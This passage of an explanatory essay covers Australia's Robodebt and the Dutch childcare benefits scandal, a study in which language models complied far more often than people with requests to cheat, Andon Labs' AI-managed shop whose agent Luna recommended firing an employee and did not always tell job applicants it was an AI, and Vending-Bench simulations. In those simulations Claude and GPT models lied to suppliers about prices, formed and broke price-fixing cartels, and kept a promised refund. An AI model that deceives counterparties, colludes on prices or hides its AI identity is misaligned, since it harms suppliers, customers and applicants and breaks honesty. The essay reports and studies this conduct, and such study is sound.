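It managed this by making recipients do the investigating. They had to go online and disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. In trials, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76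 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

The software matched records, averaged wages and issued debts. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. But people had decided that an average could prove a debt, that recipients had to disprove it, and that the search would go back several years. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as a rigid system of business rules. Such a system is unlikely to have developed an aim of its own.

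In 2015, before the website was ready, department staff ran a manual version of the scheme. They too used the tax office's figures to raise a debt if nobody replied. Staff could therefore apply the unlawful rule without automation, but the automated scheme sent 20,000 letters a week and reached far more people than they could have dealt with by hand.

### Who wanted the savings, and who objected

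The government that took office in 2013 had promised to reduce the budget deficit. In January 2015 the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected its package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through what became Robodebt. Officials in the Department of Human Services had come up with the idea themselves. The commission found that they did so under a pervasive sense of pressure, because senior staff knew what the minister wanted.

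A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits, and its staff objected early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists their warnings. In November 2014 an acting director, David Mason, wrote that the method was flawed because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. In-house lawyers raised the same concern. In January 2015 a more senior manager told Human Services that his department did not support the proposal because it was probably unlawful and would produce inaccurate results.

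A briefing in February 2015 warned Morrison that the plan would need a change in the law, and on 20 February he approved further work on both the plan and the legal change. Eleven days later, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. It also falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

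The commission concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the plan still used averaging and did not ask why the legal obstacle had disappeared. Morrison rejects that finding. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people and found that Morrison had not acted corruptly, but that Mark Withnell, a general manager in Human Services, had corruptly misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The two inquiries' findings on Morrison are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty to ask a question without being corrupt. The anti-corruption inquiry also covered only a few events, so it is a poor guide to how responsibility should be shared among everyone involved.

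### How the scheme lasted until 2019

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Ombudsman's staff also asked for the earlier advice. Officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem.

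The anti-corruption inquiry found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Two years earlier she had emailed colleagues her concerns about averaging. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report as proof whenever anyone criticised Robodebt.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because an average could not show what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people knew about them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permitted, but officials never asked for a final version.

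Two women then took the department to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, so no ruling was needed, but her case prompted the government's lawyers to consult the solicitor-general. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. InDaily's *Minister vowed to 'double down' on illegal robodebt* (2023) reports that Renée Leon, who then ran the department, testified that the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, reacted by wanting to "double down". Leon had a reputation to defend, and according to SBS, a later inquiry found that she had broken the public service's code of conduct 13 times and her predecessor, Kathryn Campbell, 12 times. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and it settled the case of the second woman, Amato.

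*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement, lists the final sums. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid a further $112 million under a 2021 settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation. Most claimants whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to a relative's death.

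The evidence changed a lot between the two settlements. The judge who approved the first doubted that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy (The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021)). The royal commission then released thousands of documents. After reading its report, Beach called the continuation of the scheme from 2017 "clearly disreputable". But he was approving the second settlement, not ruling after a trial, and no court has tried the claim that officials knowingly broke the law.

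### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use registered childcare receive a benefit that covers most of the cost. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded stricter checks. The tax authority's benefits office began to use a model trained on earlier applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores but could not see the reasons for them.

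One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office did not need the information to decide who qualified. Officials also discriminated without the model. When they suspected fraud among some Ghanaian applicants, they listed every applicant with Ghanaian nationality.

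A high score led only to a check, but officials then applied a recovery rule that ruined families. If parents could not prove that they had paid their entire share of the childcare cost, the office reclaimed the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €1,800 of their €2,000 share. Reducing the benefit in proportion to the unpaid part of the bill would create a debt of about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents would owe €10,000.

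This rule came from the benefits office's interpretation of the law, not from software. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that interpretation for years. Some lower-court judges tried to help parents, but the Council kept to the strict interpretation until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed smaller repayments. It later admitted that it had taken too long to change its position.

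In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

The model made families without Dutch nationality more likely to face a check, and the recovery rule meant that a check could bankrupt them. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the same harm more evenly. It is hard to say how much of the total harm began with a risk score, because many of the worst-affected families came under suspicion a different way, when a fraud team stopped the benefits of everyone who used a particular childminding agency.

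### Officials as a brake

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the discretion of human officials helps keep a state aligned with its citizens. These two cases are a partial test of that claim.

Some officials tried to slow Robodebt. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote in early 2016 that the department was asking staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed. A year later she emailed the head of the department, Campbell, to say that someone was misleading Campbell about the scheme. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

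Tenille Collins, a director in the same department, had more effect. She told the royal commission that in December 2016 she authorised staff to switch off the process that automatically issued debts to people who did not reply, and that it stayed off until late 2017. Three months after giving the authorisation, she admitted it to her deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly. Collins testified that Golightly screamed at her for about an hour and had often threatened her job (The Canberra Times). Golightly died before she could give her own account. If Collins's account is right, a middle-ranking official stopped one of the harshest parts of the scheme for most of a year.

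Other officials kept the scheme going. Withnell misled colleagues and Wilson misled the Ombudsman. The royal commission found that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent, because the promised savings were impossible without averaging (The Northern Daily Leader). The anti-corruption inquiry did not consider her conduct corrupt. The royal commission expressed dismay in its preface at how far public servants would go to oblige ministers looking for savings (reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

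Staff at the Dutch benefits office examined files throughout, and they too applied the rule. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020.

So human staff cannot be relied on to stop an unlawful or cruel rule, especially when their superiors want the result. They mattered most where the process could not go ahead without them. Under Australia's old reviews, a debt did not arise until an officer had looked into the case, so an officer who had doubts or too much work slowed the system by not acting. Under Robodebt, a debt arose unless someone intervened, so Taylor's objections did not stop the letters going out, and Collins could make a difference only because she controlled a switch.

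Robodebt served ministers' goal of saving money, not a machine's goal. The department already recovered overpayments before Robodebt, but staff time limited how much of this work it could do. The software removed that limit, as the purchasing assistant did in the hospital example.

### Do people refuse more often than models?

Neither scandal can show what would have happened if machines had replaced the officials who objected. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) directly compared how people and models responded to a small temptation to cheat.

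Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
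|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Participants who cheated by writing rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a two as a six. Those using the dial could ask for more money and leave the method to the program. A minister who asks for savings and leaves officials to find them is in a similar position, although the experiment is not evidence of what any minister intended.

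In another part of the study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to people and language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. About half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though refusing cost them money. The researchers repeated the test with a task in which participants reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, and the models with roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

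The difference grows when a plan needs several agents to cooperate. If five officials must each carry out a dishonest step, and each independently complies 40 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. If five models each independently comply 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. Five copies of the same model would probably make similar choices, which would raise the success rate.

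Real officials are not independent either, which is the main reason not to apply the experiment directly to government. The human agents in the experiment were strangers on the internet with a few cents at stake. They had no boss, no career to protect and no colleagues who had already agreed. They also knew the request was dishonest, whereas many officials who worked on Robodebt may have believed the scheme was lawful. The study measured how willing people were to refuse when they had little to lose, and officials under pressure would probably refuse less often.

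The models are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently. Köbis and colleagues found that warnings reduced cheating, but the most reliable warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty did much less. A welfare department could use the same method only if it knew in advance which dishonest act to forbid, and the people who wanted the savings might be writing the instructions.

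In the study's die task, participants requested about as much cheating from human agents as from models. The difference in the tax task was small, with participants telling models to declare 83 per cent of income on average and people 85 per cent. These results give little support to the idea that people ask machines to do things they wouldn't ask of other people. The choice of controls affected requests much more than whether the agent was human.

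### AI in casework in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed that a public body audit such systems.

An April opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that the government has not followed this advice. According to the article, people can ask for a review of some current automated assessments, but the reviewer can only send the case back to the system for a new assessment. An opinion article is limited evidence of how a programme works in practice. If the description is accurate, such a review can correct wrong information about a person but not a faulty rule. For the student in the earlier example, repeating the averaging would produce the same $5,850.

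The United States has put the human check at a different point. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial in six states. Private contractors use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as some knee operations and skin substitutes. The software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment does not qualify. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request, and patients keep their usual right to appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

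This arrangement reverses Robodebt's, because the harmful outcome can't happen until a person acts. But the contractors earn a share of Medicare's savings, so the clinician works for a company that gains from refusals. The agency in charge describes the technology only broadly, as including AI and machine learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of a case the system prepares before the clinician sees it, or whether it works through the file independently, as an AI agent would. It would help to know how often clinicians overrule the software and how many refusals are overturned on appeal.

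Germany's administrative procedure law allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. This protects officials' freedom to make exceptions where the law allows them. The rule might not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, because calculating a debt looks like simple arithmetic, and the officials who knew it wasn't had kept that out of the Cabinet proposal.

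## A shop managed by a language model: Andon Market

Robodebt's software applied a rule that officials had written, whereas the language model that manages Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco, writes the staff rules, orders the stock, sets the prices and chooses whom to hire. The start-up Andon Labs opened the shop in April 2026 as an experiment and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as email and a payment card, that it can use without asking first. In July the company dismissed one of the shop's employees on Luna's recommendation. Perrigo (2026) reported the dismissal in TIME the following month, in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

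### Project Vend

Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on a much smaller shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran it in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, the two companies moved Claudius to newer models and gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a record of what it had paid for each item, a web browser and a way to collect payment before placing an order. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up a product's cost and delivery time before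 quoting either to a customer. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because procedures help a business remember past mistakes.

Giving Claudius a boss helped much less. The boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Cash arrived, but it approved roughly eight out of nine requests to treat customers leniently and tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that they ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. Christiano raised this concern in 2019 when he wrote about machines overseeing other machines, though he had more serious failures in mind.

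Both agents were also easy to fool and had little knowledge of the law. They were about to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought in January when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius accepted without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Wall Street Journal reporters testing the system in their newsroom manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

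### What Luna controls

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and commissioned a muralist. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone. The shop stocks candles, prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

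*On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, reports that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on commission and changed the staff schedule. It refers broken tools and uncertain questions of strategy to "the Board", its name for the people above it. Andon Labs signed the lease, put up the money and formally employs the staff, so in practice it owns the outcomes, although the post claims that Luna does. The description of the shop as "AI-owned" on Andon Market's website is a slogan, and whether the law could ever make it true is a separate question.

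Employees have guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. When the company opened the shop, it wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added that this was true "for now" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Some of Luna's mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It also tried to hire a painter who turned out to be in Afghanistan. In June, two researchers from a hospital's digital psychiatry division visited and found a more basic weakness, which was that the shop could not sell them anything while Luna was offline. Customers buy things by picking up a wired telephone and talking to Luna. Luna relied on an employee to unlock the door each morning, but nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take cash or a card. The researchers then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to buy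 two mugs. Some of the emails went unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken.

### Hiring by telephone

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after one call. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that it would not lead with this in a job listing, because it would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is a recruiter's reasoning, and it serves the shop at the applicants' expense. Someone who would rather not work for a machine can act on that preference only if they know about the machine before accepting. (Anyone who took the job would have found out soon enough.)

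Several people got jobs through Luna's offers, mostly because Andon Labs had agreed to honour them. The offers came with a contract and a wage from a company that could be sued if it did not pay. In Project Vend, Claudius had also tried to hire someone, after an employee reported thefts from its fridge. It asked him to become its security officer and began negotiating pay at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The attempt ended when a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

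### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Luna wrote a handbook for the staff before they started. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and that repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. With only six on-time arrivals, the employee must have been late for the third time by the ninth shift, so a warning was probably due by then.

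It did not come, because Luna had lost track of the handbook. A language model can use only the text in front of it at a given moment, so an agent that works for months has to save notes and search them later, but Luna did not search its notes. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift that the employee worked alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

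*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew its approval. The employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to a store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

Eventually someone at Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to do a "deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. The person from Andon Labs replied that formal conversations had already taken place. 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TIME report, adds that members of the team had held these conversations in person, without success. Luna then reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal,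 citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final written warning with two weeks to improve as an alternative. Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person delivered it.

Reports disagree about how strict Luna had been before this. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. That is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' own finding, as TechFeed relays it, that its two AI managers gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The most likely explanation is that the earlier warnings came from people at Andon Labs. If so, Luna could not have found the deciding fact in its own records and had to take it on trust.

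Andon Labs believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a human employee. That claim is too broad, because Amazon's warehouse system was generating dismissals for low productivity by 2019, and the Dutch regulator found that Uber's system had closed drivers' accounts automatically. Luna did something new by weighing a messy record and giving reasons, whereas those systems compared a number with a threshold. But a person raised the question, supplied part of the evidence and rejected Luna's first answer, so Luna had less influence over the result than the headlines suggest.

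### The same case put to seven models

Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven AI models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs has not explained why. The company also tested the older GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

Three runs are too few to rank the models. A model that recommends dismissal 80 per cent of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time. A model with GPT-4o's 20 per cent rate would have about the same chance of never recommending it in three runs, so Terra may be no more lenient than GPT-4o. The replays also show only what a model recommends once someone has asked the question, whereas Luna had trouble noticing that there was a question to ask.

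Reports differ about which model was running the shop. The Star, which quotes Andon Labs' blog post about the dismissal, and TechFeed both name Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The evidence favors Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, though Andon Labs may have switched models after the shop opened.

All the models were much more lenient with the applicant for the vacancy, who had changed jobs often and had missed the first scheduled interview. In the replays, the models recommended hiring in all 21 runs and treated the many jobs as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the last employee, they decided in 18 of the 21 runs to check references first. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references, but it arranged a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs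 finally required at least one reference to answer before the applicant could be hired. None did, and the applicant did not get the job.

The lesson is similar to the one from Project Vend. Reminding the models to be careful changed their plan but mostly not their conclusion, whereas a fixed requirement determined the conclusion.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under a similar agent called Mona. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Mona handles everything from Swedish permit applications to the supply of coffee beans. According to Fortune, when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, held telephone interviews and made offers, all on its own.

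Mona's purchasing was about as good as Luna's. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

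The two agents managed people in much the same way. Together they approved all 26 requests for time off that they received. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that draws on Andon Labs' research, adds that seven of these requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the business closed. It also reports that the agents paid above the market rate and raised their offers when applicants asked for more.

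In San Francisco this generosity came close to breaking the law, and may have broken it. An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. California can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day of work, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would be liable for any violation. Luna later wrote, according to LobsterBlog, that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". Because the employee had asked for the schedule, neither the employee nor Luna had any reason to object to it. Labour law limits working time partly because workers who need money will agree to work too much, and a manager inclined to say yes does not protect them from this.

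The employees seem divided. One of Luna's staff told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". He said a colleague's dismissal had not worried him because the colleague had been unreliable. Ynet reports that workers found having an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but does not identify who used those words.

### Where the money went

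The shop's account held $100,000 in March and $61,186 five months later. The balance fell by about $7,800 a month, and at that rate the money would run out in less than eight months, long before the end of the lease. The shop's true losses may be lower, since part of the spending went on opening the shop and on goods it could still sell. Luna's only target was to make a profit, and the shop had not made one, though Andon Labs says it never expected the shop to do so.

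Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, attributes the loss to Luna's lenient management and poor commercial judgement. The lateness can explain only a little of it. If all 17 late arrivals had delayed opening by 68 minutes, as one did, the shop would have lost about 19 hours of trading, roughly a third of the 56 hours a week listed on its website. Absences at short notice probably lost the shop a few more days. A larger cause is probably that few people want what the shop sells. A reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September and, according to Slashdot, found no customers and nothing useful to buy. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires was more worried about the shop's failure to make money than about his colleague's dismissal.

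### The charge that it is a publicity stunt

Barmann says the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, and concedes that his own article contributes to the marketing. Considerable evidence supports him. Andon Labs makes its money mainly by testing AI models for the companies that develop them, so attention brings it customers. The shop's website lists the newspapers and television stations that have covered it. In September, while the shop was still losing money, the company announced that it was opening up the platform the shop runs on.

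Petersson told NBC News, as quoted by Moneywise, that the purpose is to learn how to build more ethical systems and to be open about the models' shortcomings. The published record supports him to some extent. The company reported that its manager forgot its own handbook and that people had to remind it to act, which a company interested only in looking good would be unlikely to disclose.

The two motives can coexist. The evidence is weaker than it would be from an ordinary shop, because Andon Labs wrote the prompts, chose which conversations to publish and gained from being able to announce a first. It also asked a leading question, whether the employee was the right fit. Nobody outside the company has run the same case with a neutral question, such as a request to summarise the month's attendance. That would be easy to do and would show how much of the recommendation came from the wording.

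Andon Labs' profile on the website of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The experiment is also in some tension with that view, because people in the loop at Andon Market blocked a doubtful hire and checked the dismissal before it took effect. They could do this because the lab was watching one shop closely. A company with a thousand such shops would have to pay for the same attention at each one, which would make the profile's scepticism easier to share.

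### An assigned goal and a trained habit

Andon Labs assigned Luna the goal of making a profit. But Luna tended to give employees what they asked for, even when the shop had to close as a result.

Forgetfulness explains why Luna failed to apply the rule on lateness, but not why it approved leave at short notice, because that request was in front of it when it said yes. Anthropic had seen the same tendency in Claudius and suspected that training models to be helpful had led Claudius to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the habit came from training for another purpose and competed with the instruction to make money.

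Swapping the model could help trace a shop manager's habits to its training, as it could with the hospital assistant, and Andon Labs has done something close to this. In a set of situations where the interests of the business and its employees conflicted, GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, favoured the employees 63 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the business 74 per cent of the time. LobsterBlog, the source of these figures, does not describe the situations or give their number. If the figures are roughly right, a shop's staff would be treated quite differently depending on which company had trained their manager, even if the owner's instructions were the same.

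This is much milder than the influence-seeking Christiano described. Luna did not hide its leniency, and two messages from a person were enough to change its response from forgiving the employee to recommending dismissal. An owner could probably make Luna harsher by asking.

Petersson expects that developers will supply one anyway. He told Inc. that they are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. His company, Andon Labs, says it overrules Luna only when a decision is illegal or unethical. That safeguard would do little to prevent such firings, because in most of the United States an employer can lawfully dismiss someone for almost any reason, or for none.

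## Language models running rival businesses in a simulated market

Luna gave in easily as a shop manager, but closely related models have behaved far more ruthlessly in a simulation Andon Labs built before it opened the shop. Each model runs a vending machine and tries to end the year with as much money as possible. Some have lied to suppliers and formed cartels to fix prices. One planned to take control of a competitor's supplies.

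### One vending machine for a year

The first version tested whether a model could stay organised over a long task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs that failed after the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The test also had a safety purpose, because many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire capital.

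Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A model's run ends if it misses the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The model is instructed to maximise profit and told that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year.

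In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is still scored on its own balance.

Some coverage has confused the solo version of the simulation with the Arena, where models compete. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, averaged about $11,182 when it ran alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that figure as its result against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The Vending Times error makes Opus 5, which broke the most agreements, appear to be the winner.

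### False quotes and price cartels

The misconduct began with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to the unofficial website Claude World, the model told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. The claim won it a 40 per cent discount, although it had been buying from the supplier's competitors and placed only one more order. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then decided not to pay. The model also organised price-fixing in the Arena. Claude World reports that this involved all three of its rivals, while TechRadar reports that it involved one, over bottled water.

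Opus 4.7 behaved much the same way in April and lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics. Altman was praising his own product, but Andon Labs also found that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, was milder and worse at business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that it still fixed prices, though less often, and found no other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than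 a short-term gain.

Claude Fable 5 went back to the earlier pattern in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose a cartel in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. (If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in ten.)

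Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed reports that the model once refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Regulators would find that case harder to deal with than the open cartels because it involves no agreement.

### A price floor of $2.15

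In July, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated tourist street. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because each went by a human name. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that when all three were paying $1.50 a bottle, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol promptly cut its own price to $2.14.

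Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed rather than committed fraud. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management gave the same reply to every complaint, saying it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never acted.

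The agreement was fragile because a seller could gain a lot by undercutting the others and lose little when they responded. Suppose tourists buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each of the three sellers sells 100 bottles and earns $65. A seller who drops to $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192, which is $127 more. If the others responded by selling at cost, that seller would lose its usual $65 daily profit, and two days of this would wipe out the gain. But Opus 5 only matched Sol's new price. If Kimi K3 did too, each seller, including Sol, would earn $64 a day, just $1 less than under the agreement.

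TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, yet later proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. The broken truces are a bad sign for anyone who relies on the model's word, but they probably helped the simulated customers, who pay less when a cartel collapses.

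### Whether dishonesty pays

By September, the newest models were no longer forming cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three colluded in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. All three still deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

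In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
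| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
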